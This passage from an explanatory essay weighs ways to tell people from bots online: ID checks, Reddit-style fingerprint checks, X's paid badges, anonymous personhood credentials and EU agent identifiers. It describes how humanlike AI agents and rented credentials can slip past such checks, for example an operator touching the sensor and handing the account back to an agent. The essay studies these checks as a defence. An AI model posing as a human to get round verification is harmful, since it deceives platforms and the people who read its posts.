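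Checking a passport or driving license is stronger. A gibberish name matches no document, so a thorough check would have blocked accounts like these at sign-up. But it doesn't stop a real person from opening an account, passing the check and selling the login. It also leaves the platform, or a contractor, with a store of identity documents that would attract thieves.

Reddit's check applies only to accounts that behave like machines, and it needn't reveal a name. It can be as simple as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. It works against software that runs unattended, but a dormant account does nothing suspicious, and a humanlike agent may never trigger the check. If it does, its operator can touch the sensor and hand the account back to the agent. Doing this for 300 accounts would be tedious, so the check still has some value against large operations.

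A badge can also be worse than no check at all. X's blue mark once meant that the company had confirmed who someone was, but later anyone could buy it with a subscription. The European Commission fined X €120 million partly because people could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone, but it forbids them to mislead people by claiming to have done so. A covert operator could gain credibility for the price of a subscription, though the purchase left a payment record, which a free account doesn't. The fine fell on X, which was easy to identify, and didn't make it any easier to fine the people who had bought marks for fake personas.

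### Proving personhood without a name

Suppose the town wants one account per resident in its forum without learning who posts what. A clerk could put a different code in each of several thousand identical envelopes, shuffle them, and let each resident who shows identification take one. She ticks off each name so that nobody gets two. She knows who has an envelope but not which code is inside, and the forum receives only the codes.

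Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital version that would work across many sites. It needs two properties. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and nobody can link what the person does on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. One design that achieves this goes as follows:

1. The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person and has no credential yet.
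2. Her phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a scrambled version, which can't be turned back into the secret, to its list of valid credentials.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to compute a tag, and sends the tag.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the forum that the tag comes from some secret on the list without revealing which one.
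5. The forum refuses any tag that it has already registered.

The calculation always gives the same tag for the same forum, so she can't open a second account there, and a ban sticks. For another site it gives an unrelated tag, so the two sites can't match them up. The issuer knows that she holds a credential but not where she uses it. (A site can still see her internet connection, so the credential hides her only from the people who would have identified her by it.)

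An issuer's limit on credentials per person weakens as a site accepts more issuers. If a site accepted credentials from three issuers that each gave a person only one, each person could open three accounts, which is still far fewer than several hundred.

### Rented people

Requiring a credential is the strongest of the checks against warehoused accounts, provided that platforms apply it to old accounts too. If they require one only from new users, warehoused accounts become more valuable.

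Buyers would then have to rent credentials from real people, and some people would certainly agree. At an invented price of $10 a month each, 575,000 credentials would cost $5.75 million a month, which would make most scams unprofitable. The campaign's 300 personas would cost $3,000 a month, which a political budget could easily cover, although recruiting 300 accomplices who all keep quiet would be harder than paying them. The lone nurse would need only one credential, which a staff member could lend. Issuers can make credentials expire, and sites can occasionally ask for a fresh fingerprint, but neither measure stops a person who is willing to help.

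The staff member risks losing his own access to the forum. If the forum bans the nurse, it also bans his tag, and he can't open another account there with the same credential. Nobody can fine him, though, because the mathematics that protects honest users also prevents enforcers from learning whose credential it was. Credentials therefore limit how many accounts an operator can have without identifying the operator.

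The resident with the zoning plan would also be lending her credential to an agent, but in her case the credential does some good. If forty residents each send an agent's letter with a valid credential, the council knows that forty people stand behind the letters, which no label could show. It still doesn't know who wrote them or how much thought went into them. That may not matter for counting, but it matters to a neighbor who wants to argue only with humans, and the credential doesn't help him.

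### Identifiers for agents

Giving an agent its own identifier, which shows what it is and whom it works for, is a better way to delegate than lending it a credential. The European Commission lists credentials among the ways an agent can meet its disclosure duty, and says agents could prove their identity verifiably "to the extent feasible". A footnote in its guidelines mentions the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which are apps that hold official digital documents, and the proposed European Business Wallets for companies.

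Such a wallet would store electronic attestations, statements digitally signed by a recognized body. An attestation might confirm that an agent belongs to a company and may place orders for it. A shop receiving an order could check the signature and see which company to bill, and the company could withdraw the permission later.

This is only an example in the guidelines, and it depends on operators wanting their agents recognized. Someone who buys accounts from a warehouse will run them as ordinary human accounts and show no identifier. Identifiers would help only on a site that required everyone to show either a personhood credential or an agent identifier, because elsewhere an account with neither passes for a person by default. Even then, a business wallet would show only that a company exists. Front organizations can be properly registered, so the sham institutes in OpenAI's reports might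 have qualified for a wallet.

The Commission wants agents to disclose whom they act for. That suits the shop, but it is awkward for a resident who posts under a pseudonym, because her agent would reveal her name. An attestation could confirm that the agent acts for a resident of the town without identifying her, but the guidelines leave open whether that would be enough.

### What verification costs

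A drawback of all these checks, to some degree, is that people with good reasons to hide would have to trust someone. A whistleblower who uploads her passport has to trust the platform, and a hack or subpoena could expose her. With a personhood credential, she has to trust cryptography that she can't inspect and an issuer that knows she has signed up. If the issuer is her government, it could deny or revoke its critics' credentials. Adler and colleagues count free expression, equal access and the power of issuers among the main problems to solve.

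The usual reply is to let people choose among several issuers, including private ones. This protects a critic from any single issuer, but it lets each person open more accounts. A site therefore gives up some protection against fake crowds to gain protection against a hostile issuer.

Defenders of credentials can also answer Lamo and Calo's worry about people wrongly accused of being bots. A credential would let an accused person show that a human holds the account without revealing her name, although it couldn't show that she writes her own posts. She would be clearly better off than if she had to hand over a passport, but worse off than on today's open forums, where nobody asks her for anything.

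A site could make verification optional and let unverified people post. Optional checks tend to become compulsory in practice, since readers may come to treat anyone without a badge as a probable bot. In the United States, a law requiring verification would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which does not bind private platforms. The Supreme Court relied on that amendment in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

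The more ordinary problem is that some people have no passport or recent phone, or don't want a machine to scan their face. A rule that shuts them out of a discussion distorts it too. Even the town's envelopes would exclude some people, most likely those who can't get to the clerk's office during the day.
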